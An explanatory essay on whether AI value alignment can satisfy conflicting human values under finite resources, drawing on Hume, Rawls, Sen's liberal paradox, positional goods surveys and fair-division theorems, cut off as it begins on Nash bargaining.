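# Can conflicting human values all be satisfied when resources are finite?

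## What it means to satisfy conflicting values together

Value alignment is the task of making an AI system act in accordance with human values, but this definition does not specify whose values. People want incompatible things, and any system would have only finite land, matter and energy with which to serve them. Some writers nonetheless expect that a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human in nearly every field, could serve everyone well. Whether it could depends partly on how much there is to share and partly on what people want. Philosophers and economists were arguing about both long before computers existed.

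Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, thinks that alignment researchers have mostly overlooked the difficulty. In *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), he observed that they tend to picture either a single user, such as the passenger in a self-driving car, or all of humanity facing a common catastrophe. Many real cases lie in between. A household robot might serve two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease, and it cannot please all five all of the time. A system that advises a platoon has to consider the lieutenant, the sergeants and the ordinary soldiers, who all want to survive but have different career interests, as well as the enemy and several thousand civilians.

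Miller has two complaints. First, he doubts that any system that learns preferences by watching people could model the complexity that arises when many agents with different payoffs can form shifting factions. A capable enough system might manage this, but his second complaint would apply even to a system that modelled people perfectly. As long as living beings reproduce and compete for finite resources, he wrote, some conflict of interest will remain, so no system can be fully aligned with humanity unless humanity becomes a single organism without internal conflicts.

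A commenter whom Miller addresses as Charlie replied that the world could still improve in ways that nearly everyone would welcome. For example, he thought it obvious that someone dying of cancer should be saved. Some wants, such as the wish to dominate or to kill, may never be satisfiable all the time, so Charlie advised building a system that does the good things that are possible. Miller agreed in principle but doubted that this would work in practice. He answered that people cannot even agree to put much public money into longevity research, and that the billions who believe mortality is natural and necessary might regard a system that invented regenerative medicine as evil. When another commenter said that at least nobody wants an AI that tortures everyone to death, Miller pointed to groups that advocate human extinction.

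Miller and Charlie disagree largely because they use different standards. Miller's "full" alignment requires that no conflict remain. Charlie compares the future with the present, and a world full of conflict can still be better than today's for almost everybody in it. Miller's point about regenerative medicine does address Charlie's standard, since it describes an apparent gain for all that some people would count as a loss by their own values. But the number of such people is an empirical question, and Miller offers no survey or other count to support his "billions".

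In *Personal Universes* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, splits value alignment into three problems: learning what each person values, combining those values in a way acceptable to all, and building a system that carries out the combination. He assumes that someone will solve the first and calls the second the hardest. He argues that centuries of moral philosophy suggest nobody can merge people's moral preferences without sacrificing somebody's interests, and that research on voting supports a similar conclusion. He proposes giving each person a separate simulated universe instead of merging their values. Conflict over resources belongs to the second problem, because even if a system had a perfect record of what every living person wants and did exactly what its builders intended, somebody would still have to decide who gets what.

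"Acceptable to all" can mean several things. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the central task for theorists is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection even though their moral beliefs differ widely. Acceptance alone doesn't make terms fair, because people sometimes accept unfair terms when they have no better option. Gabriel also distinguishes a minimalist aim, tying AI to some plausible scheme of human value and avoiding unsafe outcomes, from a maximalist aim, aligning it with the best scheme for a whole society or the world. A system could meet the minimalist aim without settling anything about how resources are divided.

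### Three standards and one piece of land

An allocation specifies who gets which resources, or whose values those resources serve. It achieves *full satisfaction* if every party gets the outcome it ranks highest. It achieves *near-full satisfaction* if every party gets almost all the value it could get if it controlled everything. It is *acceptable* if it leaves no party worse off, by its own values, than its fallback, which is what that party gets if the parties reach no agreement (bargaining theorists call this the disagreement point). In economics, a *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Moving from the fallback to an acceptable allocation is therefore a Pareto improvement if at least one party prefers that allocation to the fallback.

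Suppose two farmers, Ana and Ben, share 100 units of land. If Ana needs 30 units and Ben needs 60, both can have what they need, with ten units left over. If Ana needs 30 and Ben needs 80, they need 110 units in total, so no division of the land can satisfy both.

Whether they can come close depends on how much value they lose when they get less land than they want. Suppose a farm loses value in proportion to the land it lacks. Then 27 units for Ana and 73 for Ben give her 90 per cent of the value she could get with all the land to herself, and him about 91 per cent. That is near-full satisfaction if "almost all" means nine tenths, but not if it means 95 per cent. But if Ben wants the land for a reservoir that is useless below 80 units, 73 units are worth nothing to him. Giving him 80 leaves Ana with 20, only two thirds of what she wanted.

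In the ordinary farms example, suppose that without an agreement Ana and Ben would quarrel, neglect most of the land and end up with 20 units each. Any division that gives each of them at least 20 is then acceptable, even though the 100 units can't fully meet Ana's need for 30 and Ben's need for 80. They could split the land 20 and 80, 30 and 70, or 50 and 50. The even split is wasteful because Ana has no use for her last 20 units, so giving those to Ben is a Pareto improvement. Once the waste is gone, Ana holds between 20 and 30 units and Ben holds the rest, and any further change helps one at the other's expense. Their aims conflict over only those ten units, and both can still end up with more than they would have without an agreement.

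The acceptable standard is easy to meet partly because it takes the fallback as given. Suppose instead that both farmers want as much land as they can get, and that Ben is the stronger. Without a deal, he would seize 90 units, Ana would keep 5, and the fighting would ruin the other 5. Giving Ana 5 units and Ben 95 is then acceptable, and no Pareto improvement on that split is possible. A party with no power at all has a fallback of nothing, so every allocation is acceptable to it in this sense.

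In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American political philosopher John Rawls avoided this kind of starting point. He imagined people choosing the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, talents, strength or even what they value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains one of his reasons using John Locke's social contract, in which the parties know who they are. Rich and powerful parties can then exploit what Rawls called their "threat advantage". Women, and men without enough property, could rationally give up equal political rights to gain the benefits of political society. Everyone does better than in the state of nature, but a small class of propertied men rules. Rawls also thought that nobody can say which part of a person's benefits exceeds what they would have had outside society, because people develop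 their capacities only within one. This second objection has less force when the fallback is simply a forecast of what would happen if talks broke down, but the first is just as strong, because such a forecast will reflect who has power.

An allocation is acceptable only if it is acceptable to each party separately, which rules out ruining one person because the others would gain more in total. Many people fear this outcome from a system that optimises for humanity as a whole, and a system that adds up everyone's gains could produce it. Rawls argued that people who see themselves as equals would not agree to maximise the total, since none of them has a reason to take a lasting loss just to raise it.

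A fallback, meaning what happens if people don't agree, is also different from the present. If failing to agree would bring war, people can have reason to accept terms that leave them worse off than they are today. Charlie's comparison with today is then a stricter test than a comparison with the fallback, but it is a laxer one if things would get better without any agreement.

Very unequal allocations can be acceptable to all sides, and not only because one side is weak. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have discussed a future in which conscious software ("digital minds") massively outnumbers humans and produces far more than humans could alone. According to *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, a compromise that gave digital minds the vast majority of resources and humans a small part might be acceptable to both, whether or not it would be morally right to aim for it. Suppose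 total output grew a thousandfold and humans kept one per cent. They would have ten times what they have now, which could be close to everything they want, and the digital minds would still hold 99 per cent.

A long series of improvements that everyone likes does not show that everyone's values can be almost fully satisfied. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether future people will agree about what is good, acknowledges that people with very different worldviews agree today on the value of health, wealth and autonomy. It then describes two worldviews, each with a list of improvements in order of priority. Curing the easily curable diseases and ending extreme poverty are near the top of both lists. Further down, perhaps at a point very far from the present world, the lists no longer overlap, and pursuing a near-best future on one view rules out a near-best future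 on the other. The two sides could agree on every improvement for a century, and each could still end up with a small part of what it would have achieved alone.

### Scarcity as a condition of justice

The idea that these questions arise only because resources are limited goes back at least to the eighteenth century. In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume argued that nobody would have thought of property if nature had supplied every person with "whatever his most voracious appetites can want". There is no point in calling an object mine if, when someone takes it, I need only reach for another just as good. He observed that people leave air and water in common, although nothing is more necessary, because there is enough for even the most lavish use. They treat land the same way in fertile countries with few inhabitants. In countries where water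 is scarce and land is plentiful, people may own the water but not the land.

Hume thought abundance was only one of the conditions that would make justice useless. Unlimited benevolence would also make it useless. If I cared about my neighbour's interests as much as my own, I would have no reason to put a boundary between our fields, and Hume thought close families already come near to this. Extreme want would have the same effect. After a shipwreck, people seize whatever can save them without asking who owned it, and Hume did not think this a crime. Justice is useful between these extremes, where goods are short but work can increase them, and where people favour themselves and their friends but can learn to follow rules.

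Rawls adopted this account, crediting Hume, and called these conditions the "circumstances of justice". The external conditions are that many people live on the same territory, no one is strong enough to dominate the rest, and resources are moderately scarce, so that cooperation is worthwhile but yields less than people demand. The other conditions concern the people themselves, who have different plans of life and therefore make conflicting claims on resources. They share an interest in cooperating because all live better than they would alone, but their interests also conflict because each prefers a larger share of the proceeds. If either the conflicting claims or the moderate scarcity were absent, there would be no occasion for justice, just as there is no occasion for physical courage where nobody faces danger.

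If that is right, ending scarcity would end the problem of allocation and everyone could be fully satisfied, but Hume supposes much more than great wealth. He imagines supply that exceeds every appetite, so his supposition fails if even one want grows along with supply. He also assumes that one item is as good as another, which is true of apples but not of a holy site that two religions claim. His argument is about "external conveniencies", the things a person can take and use. Rawls remarks that saints and heroes, too, can hold irreconcilable ideals. He thinks no conflicts are more tragic than these, and more land would not obviously resolve them.

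### How value grows with resources

Whether people can reach abundance in Hume's sense depends on how much an extra unit of resources benefits someone who already has a lot. Economists describe this with utility, a number that measures how well an outcome serves someone's values. Three forms of utility function cover most of the cases that matter here. In the table, *r* is the number of units a person holds out of a total of 100. The last column shows how close a person with half the units comes to full satisfaction, measured as the utility of 50 units as a percentage of the utility of 100.

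| Form | Example | Gain from 10 to 20 units | Gain from 50 to 100 units | Value of half, relative to all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | ln *r* | 0.69 | 0.69 | 85% |
| Bounded | *r* / (*r* + 1) | 0.043 | 0.010 | 99% |
| Linear | *r* | 10 | 50 | 50% |

With logarithmic utility, each doubling of resources adds the same value, so each extra unit matters less than the last, but there is no ceiling. Bounded utility has a ceiling, here 1, and is satiable because a person with such values gets very near the ceiling with modest resources. With linear utility, twice the resources are always twice as good. An example is the wish for as many happy people as possible to exist, if each takes the same amount of land. The percentages depend on where the zero of the scale lies (for the logarithm, at one unit), so the 85 per cent is only an illustration. The numbers within a column also can't be compared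 between people, but none of the three standards needs such a comparison, because each measures a party only against its own best outcome, maximum or fallback.

A person with the bounded function from the table and a person with the linear one can both be nearly fully satisfied when they share 100 units of land. Ten units give the first person about 92 per cent of the value that all the land would give, and the remaining 90 units give the second 90 per cent. An even split would do worse by this standard, since the second person would get only 50 per cent. Two people with linear values who want the land for incompatible purposes cannot both be nearly fully satisfied. Their percentages add up to at most 100, so if one gets 90 per cent, the other gets at most 10.

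## Conflicts that scarcity causes and conflicts that it does not

Hume's account of justice suggests a way to sort conflicts. Suppose everyone had a thousand times more land, energy and manufactured goods, while the number of people and the things they want stayed the same. If two people would then have nothing left to quarrel about, scarcity caused their conflict. If they would still quarrel, greater wealth alone cannot give both of them what they want. (The number of people has to stay fixed, because a population a thousand times larger would leave each person with the same amount as before.)

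### Interchangeable resources and unique things

Conflicts over interchangeable resources are the easiest to resolve. Ana needed 30 units and Ben needed 80, so 100 units were not enough for both. With 100,000 units, both can have what they need, with 99,890 left over. Neither cares which units they get, and the same is true of most people's claims to electricity, drinking water or floor space.

Linear values are again the hard case. Suppose Ana wants as many libraries as possible, Ben wants as many concert halls as possible, and each building takes one unit of land. An even split gives each of them half of what they could have with all the land, whether there are 100 units or 100,000. Both are far better off by their own values with 100,000, but they have just as much reason to argue about the next unit. So abundance ends this kind of conflict only if the wants level off at some point.

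A conflict that began with scarcity can also outlast it. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, traces war back to tribal competition for the resources that land provides. He adds in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that religion, ethnicity, grievance and fear have since become partly independent causes, and that the effects of resource competition would persist even if the competition ended. The thousandfold test is therefore about what would settle a conflict now, regardless of what started it.

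Wealth helps much less when both sides want the same particular thing. Jews revere the Temple Mount in Jerusalem as the site of two ancient temples, and Muslims revere the same hill, where the Dome of the Rock has stood for some thirteen centuries. Neither another hill nor a perfect replica would be a substitute for either group. A timetable might satisfy people who only want to pray there, but a few want to build a third temple, which could not stand on the same spot as the Dome.

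People who compete for a unique thing sometimes want only the material it is made of. Suppose one group wants to keep the Earth as it is, while another wants to take it apart and build something with the material. The second group could use the other planets in the solar system instead, which together contain more than 400 times as much matter as the Earth. But if the second group wants the Earth itself, for example as a wilderness without people, no amount of matter elsewhere will resolve the conflict.

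### Positional goods

The economist Fred Hirsch argued in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) that economic growth can't supply everyone with certain goods, because their worth to one person depends on how many others have them. A degree helps less in getting a job when every other applicant has one. Hirsch called these positional goods. He included places that crowding spoils, but the term is used here only for goods whose worth to their owner depends on having more or better than others. A thousandfold increase in wealth would not affect this sort of conflict, because only ten people in a hundred can be in the richest tenth.

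How much this matters depends on how many people care about their relative position and how much they would give up for it. In a survey published in 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two imaginary worlds with the same prices. In the first, the respondent earned $50,000 a year and other people earned $25,000. In the second, the respondent earned $100,000 and other people earned $200,000. About half chose the first world, where they would have half the purchasing power but earn more than other people. Far fewer made the equivalent choice about vacation time.

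This was a small sample from a single institution, answering a hypothetical question. Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, asked 1,552 people in Germany a similar question. Respondents could choose €3,000 a month while others had €2,000, choose €4,000 while others had €6,000, or say they had no preference. About 33 per cent chose the lower income that put them ahead of others, while 25 per cent chose the relative advantage for leisure and 16 per cent for debt. A child's IQ was the only item for which more people chose the relative advantage than the absolute one.

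The German survey is not an exact replication. Being ahead cost a quarter of one's income instead of half, but the lead was also smaller, and respondents could say they didn't care. The survey does provide some evidence that the question measures what it is meant to. Each extra point on a seven-point index of how much people compare themselves with others was associated with a chance of choosing the higher relative income that was about four percentage points higher. That link barely changed when Behringer and colleagues controlled for respondents' work ethic, their views on economic growth and the environment, and their satisfaction with their income and leisure.

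Most people seem to care about both how much they have and how it compares with what others have. Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman found this in *How Much do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?* (2005), where relative consumption mattered even for vacations and insurance, and absolute consumption mattered even for cars and houses. A more sceptical view is that survey answers depend on how researchers structure the survey and on what respondents know, and that people's actual choices show that they care about real income, according to *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?*

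None of these surveys can show what people would choose if they were a thousand times richer. The German data contain two weak hints, which point in opposite directions. With all the controls included, people more satisfied with their income were slightly more likely to choose the relative advantage, which would make sense if people turn to status once they have enough. But the highest-income households were less likely to choose it than the poorest, though the difference was not statistically significant.

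In reply to the problem of positional goods, Drexler accepts that caring about relative status limits how far people's goals can be brought into line. But he thinks a vast increase in resources would mitigate this "to some degree", because everyone could have a high standard of living even if some people were far richer than others. Suppose one household has an income of $20,000 a year and another has $2 million. If both incomes grew a thousandfold, to $20 million and $2 billion, the first household would no longer be poor in any ordinary sense, though the second would still be a hundred times richer.

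Making every household richer without changing their ranking should satisfy a poor household that minded being poor and a rich one that feared losing its lead. It doesn't help a poor household that wants to overtake the rich one. People can reduce the conflict by competing in different things, so that one is the best gardener in town and another the best chess player, but this only works for those who don't mind where they stand overall.

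Drexler also concedes that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic". Abundance could even make this problem worse, because someone who wants servants needs other people to have a reason to serve, and a person with $20 million a year has little reason to take orders. Drexler connects the problem to security and claims that unequal actors could be safe from one another if defence were strong enough, though he leaves the argument for another occasion. If he is right, strong defences would protect people from being dominated, but would also frustrate anyone who wants to dominate them.

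### External preferences and Sen's paradox

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from external preferences, which are about what goods and opportunities other people get. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, repeats Dworkin's example of a white applicant who favours a law school's policy of excluding black people. His preference is personal if he favours the policy because it improves his own chances of a place, and external if he favours it because he has contempt for black people. More places at the law school would remove the first reason but not the second.

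External preferences can cause trouble even when nobody is hateful and the stakes are small. The economist Amartya Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that no rule for ranking outcomes can always respect both unanimous preferences and even a very small amount of personal liberty. His example has two people, whom later writers call Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once banned as obscene. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, would otherwise like to read it himself, and thinks it would be a waste if nobody did. The blog post *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen's explanation that Lewd wants to corrupt Prude even more than he wants to enjoy the book, and that Prude thinks reading it himself is less dangerous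 than letting Lewd read it.

The contradiction takes three steps.

1. Whether Lewd reads the book or nobody does is Lewd's own business. He would rather read it, so "Lewd reads" is better than "nobody reads".
2. Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's own business. He would rather not, so "nobody reads" is better than "Prude reads".
3. Both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads". By the Pareto principle, which says that what everyone prefers is better, "Prude reads" is better than "Lewd reads".

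The three steps form a circle, so whichever outcome society picks, another one is better. Steps 1 and 2 assume only the liberty that Sen requires, which is that at least two people each have the final say over at least one choice.

The conflict does not seem to come from having only one copy of the book. A second copy adds a fourth outcome, in which both men read it. Prude presumably likes that outcome least, while Lewd likes it most because he gets to enjoy the book and corrupt Prude.

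| Who reads | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1st | 4th |
| Prude alone | 2nd | 2nd |
| Lewd alone | 3rd | 3rd |
| Both | 4th | 1st |

Each man can now decide whether to read without affecting the other's access to a copy. Prude prefers not to read whatever Lewd does, and Lewd prefers to read whatever Prude does. If both do as they like, Lewd reads alone, which both of them rank below Prude reading alone. The social ranking is therefore still circular. "Nobody" ranks above "Prude alone" because Prude decides what Prude reads, "Lewd alone" ranks above "nobody" because Lewd decides what Lewd reads, and "Prude alone" ranks above "Lewd alone" because both men prefer it. Choosing "both" doesn't solve the problem, since "Lewd alone" ranks above it by Prude's right to decide what he reads. More copies would not help either, because neither man is complaining about the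 supply of books.

Prude and Lewd can't both be fully satisfied, since Prude's favourite outcome is Lewd's least favourite. If the fallback is that each man does as he likes, Prude reading alone is an acceptable outcome, because it is a Pareto improvement. But Prude would have to read a book he hates while Lewd went without one he would enjoy. Sen took such results as a reason to reject the Pareto principle as a universal rule, although he granted that there is something central in the idea that a community can't reject what all its members want. Chang thinks liberals can keep both principles if people are free to give up their rights. On his view Prude has a right not to read the book, which he may waive as part of a bargain.

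### Moral views about what may exist anywhere

Prude's wish concerns one other person, but some moral views apply to the whole universe. Suppose Clara wants no animal to suffer anywhere, ever, and David wants wild nature to continue, which includes predators, parasites and animals that starve in winter. Clara objects to what happens inside David's forest. She may have no use for the forest herself, so they are not competing for land in the usual way.

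A thousandfold increase in resources makes this conflict worse. If David can fill a thousand planets with wild nature instead of one, there could be a thousand times as much of what Clara most wants to prevent. Distance doesn't help her either, because she doesn't want it to happen anywhere, including places she'll never visit. This will matter for the proposal to give everyone a separate simulated world.

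Whether David and Clara can compromise depends on exactly what each of them values. If David mainly loves forests and rivers, he might accept a wilderness with no animals capable of suffering, and Clara would have nothing to object to. But if he values natural life, including hunting and disease, he would consider that wilderness fake. If Clara holds the milder view that there should be as little suffering as possible, each planet without it counts for something. Freeing half the planets from suffering would be worth no more to her than freeing none if she thinks that even one suffering animal is intolerable.

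### Disregarding external preferences

One response to the trouble caused by preferences about other people's lives is to stop counting them. Dworkin proposed this for utilitarianism, the view that the best policy is the one that produces the most total welfare or preference satisfaction. Under that view, a minority's safety can depend on how much others dislike it. Suppose that expelling a despised minority would reduce each member's welfare by 10,000 units and raise each hostile neighbour's by one unit. If there are more than 10,000 hostile neighbours for every member, expulsion increases total welfare. The British philosopher R. M. Hare dismissed such cases as fantastic, because no real Nazis had desires strong enough to outweigh their victims' suffering. Chang replies that the desires needn't be strong if enough people have them. Giving hostile preferences less weight doesn't solve the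 problem, because it only raises the threshold. At one per cent of their normal weight, the threshold in this example is a million neighbours per member.

Dworkin starts from what he sees as utilitarianism's main attraction, that it treats each person's wishes as equal to anyone else's. If external preferences count, he says, a person's chances of getting what he wants depend partly on the respect or affection others have for him, and not only on others' own demands for scarce resources. He called this a form of double counting. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that leaving these preferences out looks more like undercounting, since it denies equal concern to the people who hold them. Chang agrees that "double counting" begs the question, because counting these preferences seems excessive only to someone who has already decided that they shouldn't count. Dworkin later said that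 he meant the phrase to summarise his argument.

Dworkin also argued that a Nazi who wants Jews to have less of what they want, just because they are Jews, holds a political theory that contradicts the equality on which utilitarianism rests. A utilitarian must think that theory false, so it would be inconsistent to treat the Nazi's wish as neutrally as a taste for jazz. Chang finds two weaknesses in this argument. A utilitarian can believe that a theory is false and still count the wishes of those who hold it, though this awkwardly makes the utilitarian a sort of political pollster. The argument would also exclude wishes that come from any non-utilitarian theory, even one as different from Nazism as Rawls's. Chang still accepts a modified version of Dworkin's distinction, because he thinks it plainly wrong for racist or malicious satisfactions to count in favour of a policy.

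The proposal would make Prude's and Lewd's values compatible. Without their wishes about each other, Prude just wants not to read the book and Lewd just wants to read it, so one copy is enough for both. The proposal also removes the contempt of Dworkin's law school applicant and the simple wish to be richer than the neighbours.

Some positional conflicts remain, though. *Are Positional Externalities Different?* argues that falling behind often imposes large, tangible economic costs as well as bad feelings. If places at a good school go to families who can afford the houses nearby, a parent has a personal reason to outbid others for one of those houses. Conflicts over unique things also remain, because the wish to pray on a certain hill is personal. So do conflicts between people who want ever more land for their own use.

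Clara and David become compatible, but only because the proposal discards nearly everything they care about. It might keep David's wish to walk in a forest, but it drops Clara's objection to suffering she never sees. The animals could still count in their own right if whoever makes the allocation includes them. Otherwise the allocation ignores them, because only Clara's conviction represented their interests and the proposal discards it.

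The proposal also excludes preferences that come from love, such as a mother's wish that her son recover from an illness, because they concern what somebody else receives. Dworkin treated altruistic preferences as external because counting them can favour one group over another. A white man may wish black people no harm and still take more pleasure in the success of other white people, and counting that preference would tilt the distribution towards white people. The son need not lose by the exclusion, since his own wish to recover still counts. But a dying woman who wants nothing more for herself, and only hopes that her children will do well, would have no preferences that count.

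Several writers have proposed other rules for which preferences to count, but a rule that keeps more convictions removes fewer conflicts. The economist John Harsanyi counted only what he called personal preferences, but he included people's extra concern for family and friends. His rule keeps the mother's wish, but it is hard to say why it should not also keep the white man's sympathy for people like himself, which need not rest on any moral or political belief. The legal scholar C. Edwin Baker suggested excluding only preferences that deny people's equal worth. His rule keeps the mother's wish and excludes the Nazi's. It also keeps both Clara's and David's views, since neither denies that people are equal, so their whole conflict remains.

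Another possibility is to ignore external preferences when dividing resources but let people spend their shares as they please. This discards much less, since the mother can pay for her son's treatment and Clara can offer David something to give up a planet. Prude can also pay Lewd not to read, so preferences about other people's lives still affect outcomes through trade, to the extent that their holders can afford.

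On the definitions used here, disregarding external preferences redefines the problem, because full satisfaction depends on how people rank whole outcomes, including the parts that concern other people. If there are two copies of the book and only personal preferences count, Lewd alone reads it and both men are treated as completely satisfied. But both rank that outcome third out of four and would rather have Prude read alone.

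The redefinition may still be a good idea. One can hold that, as a matter of justice, nobody has a claim on how others live, so Prude has to put up with his unhappiness about Lewd's reading. Many people would accept this for Prude's preference or the Nazi's, but fewer would accept it for Clara's. She thinks that animals are being harmed, and "it's none of your business" is a poor answer to someone trying to protect a victim. She would need another reason to accept such an arrangement, such as the prospect of doing worse without one.

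## When a division acceptable to everyone must exist

An acceptable allocation only has to leave each party no worse off than its fallback. One nearly always exists, trivially, because the parties can agree to the outcome that would have followed if negotiations failed. If a quarrel would leave Ana and Ben with 20 units of land each, they can agree to take 20 each and leave the other 60 unused. More usefully, mathematicians and economists have proved that under certain conditions everyone can get a definite share of what they want, or do better than their fallback.

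People may not agree to such an allocation even when one exists. If Ana and Ben each expect to win 70 of the 100 units in a fight, no division gives both of them what they expect. They may fight even though at least one of them is wrong.

### At least an nth for each of n people

In the 1940s the Polish mathematician Hugo Steinhaus and his colleagues Stefan Banach and Bronisław Knaster studied how to divide a cake among people who like different parts of it. "Cake" is now the standard term for any resource that people can cut anywhere and whose parts differ, such as a stretch of land. Two people can use an ancient method in which one cuts and the other chooses. The cutter makes two pieces that she values equally, so she gets half by her own valuation whichever piece is left. The chooser takes the piece he prefers, which is worth at least half to him.

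Banach and Knaster found a method that gives each of any number *n* of people a piece worth at least 1/*n* of the whole by that person's own valuation, which is called proportionality. The American mathematicians Lester Dubins and Edwin Spanier later pictured the method as a knife moving slowly across the cake. With three people, it works as follows.

1. The knife starts at the left edge. The first person who thinks that the part to its left is worth a third of the cake calls out, takes that part and leaves.
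2. The other two stayed silent, so each of them thinks that the missing piece was worth at most a third and that at least two thirds remain.
3. The knife moves on until one of these two thinks that the next piece is worth a third of the original cake, and takes it.
4. The last person thinks that neither of the pieces already taken was worth more than a third, so what remains is worth at least a third to her.

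The same reasoning works for any number of people. In his introduction to Barbanel's *The Geometry of Efficient Fair Division*, the mathematician Alan Taylor points out that each person has a strategy that secures her share even if all the others conspire against her.

The argument assumes that people care only about their own piece and that their valuations are additive, meaning that two separate pieces together are worth the sum of their individual values. It also assumes that no single point of the cake has value by itself, so the knife can always divide a valuable piece further.

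Dividing something fairly is hardest when everyone wants exactly the same things, and differences in taste make it easier. *Extensions of Cut-and-Choose Fair Division* (Robertson and Webb, 1997) shows that if even two of *n* people disagree about the value of some piece, everyone can get a share they consider worth strictly more than 1/*n* of the whole.

### Divisions without envy or waste

The moving knife can leave people envious. The second person to leave thinks her own piece is worth exactly a third, but she may think the last person's piece is worth almost two thirds. A division is envy-free if everyone likes their own piece at least as much as anyone else's. Every envy-free division is also proportional, because each person must value at least one of the *n* pieces at 1/*n* or more, and she likes her own piece at least as much as that one.

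Procedures for avoiding envy took longer to find. According to Taylor, John Selfridge and John Conway independently found one for three people around 1960, and it never needs more than five cuts. Taylor and Steven Brams published one for any number of people in 1992, but even with four people nobody can say in advance how many cuts it will need. The statistician Jerzy Neyman had already proved in 1946 that such a division exists, by showing that a cake can always be divided among *n* people so that everyone thinks every piece is worth exactly 1/*n* of the whole.

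A division like Neyman's leaves nobody envious, but it can waste a lot of value. Suppose two people, A and B, are dividing a coast and a forest. Out of 100 points, A gives the coast 80 and the forest 20, while B gives the coast 30 and the forest 70. Within each part, every acre is equally good.

| Division | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Each gets half the coast and half the forest | 50 | 50 |
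| A gets the coast, B gets the forest | 80 | 70 |

Neyman's division here is to halve both the coast and the forest, since A and B then each value both pieces at 50. Giving A the coast and B the forest instead is a Pareto improvement, with A gaining 30 points and B gaining 20. Neither envies the other, because A values the forest at only 20 and B values the coast at only 30. No further Pareto improvement is possible, since no division can produce a total above 150 points.

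Dietrich Weller proved in *Fair division of a measurable space* (1985) that an envy-free and Pareto-efficient division always exists. However, he used a weak definition of efficiency, which requires only that no other division be better for *everyone*. Suppose A gets everything she cares about, plus a patch of desert that she considers worthless but B would like. Giving the desert to B would help him without making A worse off, but the original division still counts as efficient under Weller's definition because no other division would be better for A.

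Segal-Halevi and Sziklai (2015), in *Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting*, closed this gap by proving that the division with the largest product of everyone's values is envy-free and efficient in the usual sense, meaning that no Pareto improvement remains. In the coast and forest example, this rule selects values of 80 and 70 (product 5,600) over 50 and 50 (product 2,500).

They also found that some well-known fair methods can leave a person worse off when there is more to share. In their example, Alice and Bob divide a riverbank 5 units long by having Alice cut it and Bob choose a piece. Alice likes land more the further east it lies, and Bob mainly wants the land around the 3.5 mark. Alice cuts at 3, and Bob takes the eastern piece, worth about 7.5 to him. If another unit of land is added at the eastern end, Alice cuts at about 3.65 instead. This splits the area Bob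 likes, so his better piece is worth only about 6.1 to him. Under the product rule, nobody ends up worse off when there is more land to divide.

### Where the guarantees fail

Additive valuations imply that twice as much of the same land is always twice as good. *Representation of Convex Preferences in a Measure Space* describes this restriction as severe. If the value people place on land levels off as they get more of it, they can do much better than the theorems guarantee. When ten people share 100 units of uniform land equally, each gets 10 per cent of what the whole would be worth to them if values are linear, but about 92 per cent with the bounded function used earlier.

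Other departures from additivity make things worse. Suppose Ana and Ben each want 80 of the 100 units for a reservoir, and fewer than 80 are useless to either of them. No division gives both half of the value they place on the land, because at least one must get nothing useful. A coin toss would give each an even chance of a reservoir, which may be fair beforehand, but the loser would still get nothing.

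An indivisible object raises the same difficulty. MacTutor's *Knaster*, an article in an online history of mathematics, gives the example of parents who leave the family home to their three children. Knaster's solution uses money. Suppose the children value the house at $300,000, $240,000 and $180,000. The highest bidder takes it and pays $200,000 into a pot, since she is entitled to only a third of her own valuation. The other two take out a third of theirs, $80,000 and $60,000. That leaves $60,000, which the three split equally. By their own valuations, they end up with $120,000, $100,000 and $80,000, so each gets $20,000 more than a third of what they thought the house was worth.

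This works if the winner can pay a net $180,000 and the others would accept money in place of the house. It does not help a group that would refuse any price for the Temple Mount.

The theorems also fail when people care about what others receive. Suppose Clara, who objects to animal suffering, and David, who loves wild nature, can use 100 units of barren land only if they agree on how to divide it. Each values barren land at zero. Clara gains one point for every unit she gets but loses two for every unit that David fills with wild animals. If they split the land equally, a method that counts only her own piece would credit her with half the land's value. But she gains 50 points from her half and loses 100 from David's, so she would rather leave the land barren.

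Clara and David can still make a deal if he takes 30 units, because she is then 10 points ahead. But if she thinks a single unit of wilderness is worse than anything she could gain, every acceptable allocation gives David no wilderness. Sen's paradox, in which personal liberty clashes with unanimous preference, also depends on preferences that these theorems exclude.

Finally, 1/*n* may be far too little. Among eight billion people with linear values, it is an eight-billionth of what each could get alone, which is far from full satisfaction. It can also fall short of a vital need. If 100 villagers share 100 units of electricity equally, one who needs five units to run a ventilator can't run it. And a landowner who could keep 40 per cent of the land without a deal won't accept an equal tenth.

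The shares don't have to be equal, however. Barbanel shows that, for any set of percentages adding up to 100, there is a division in which everyone agrees that each piece is worth its assigned percentage. So one person could get 40 per cent and six others 10 per cent each. The percentages have to be chosen separately, and one way to choose them is to look at what each person could get without an agreement.

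### Bargaining from a fallback

In 1950 the American mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to bargaining problems that starts from the fallback. If *u* is a party's utility under the agreement and *d* is its utility under the fallback, his solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains:

(*u*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>A</sub>) × (*u*<sub>B</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>)

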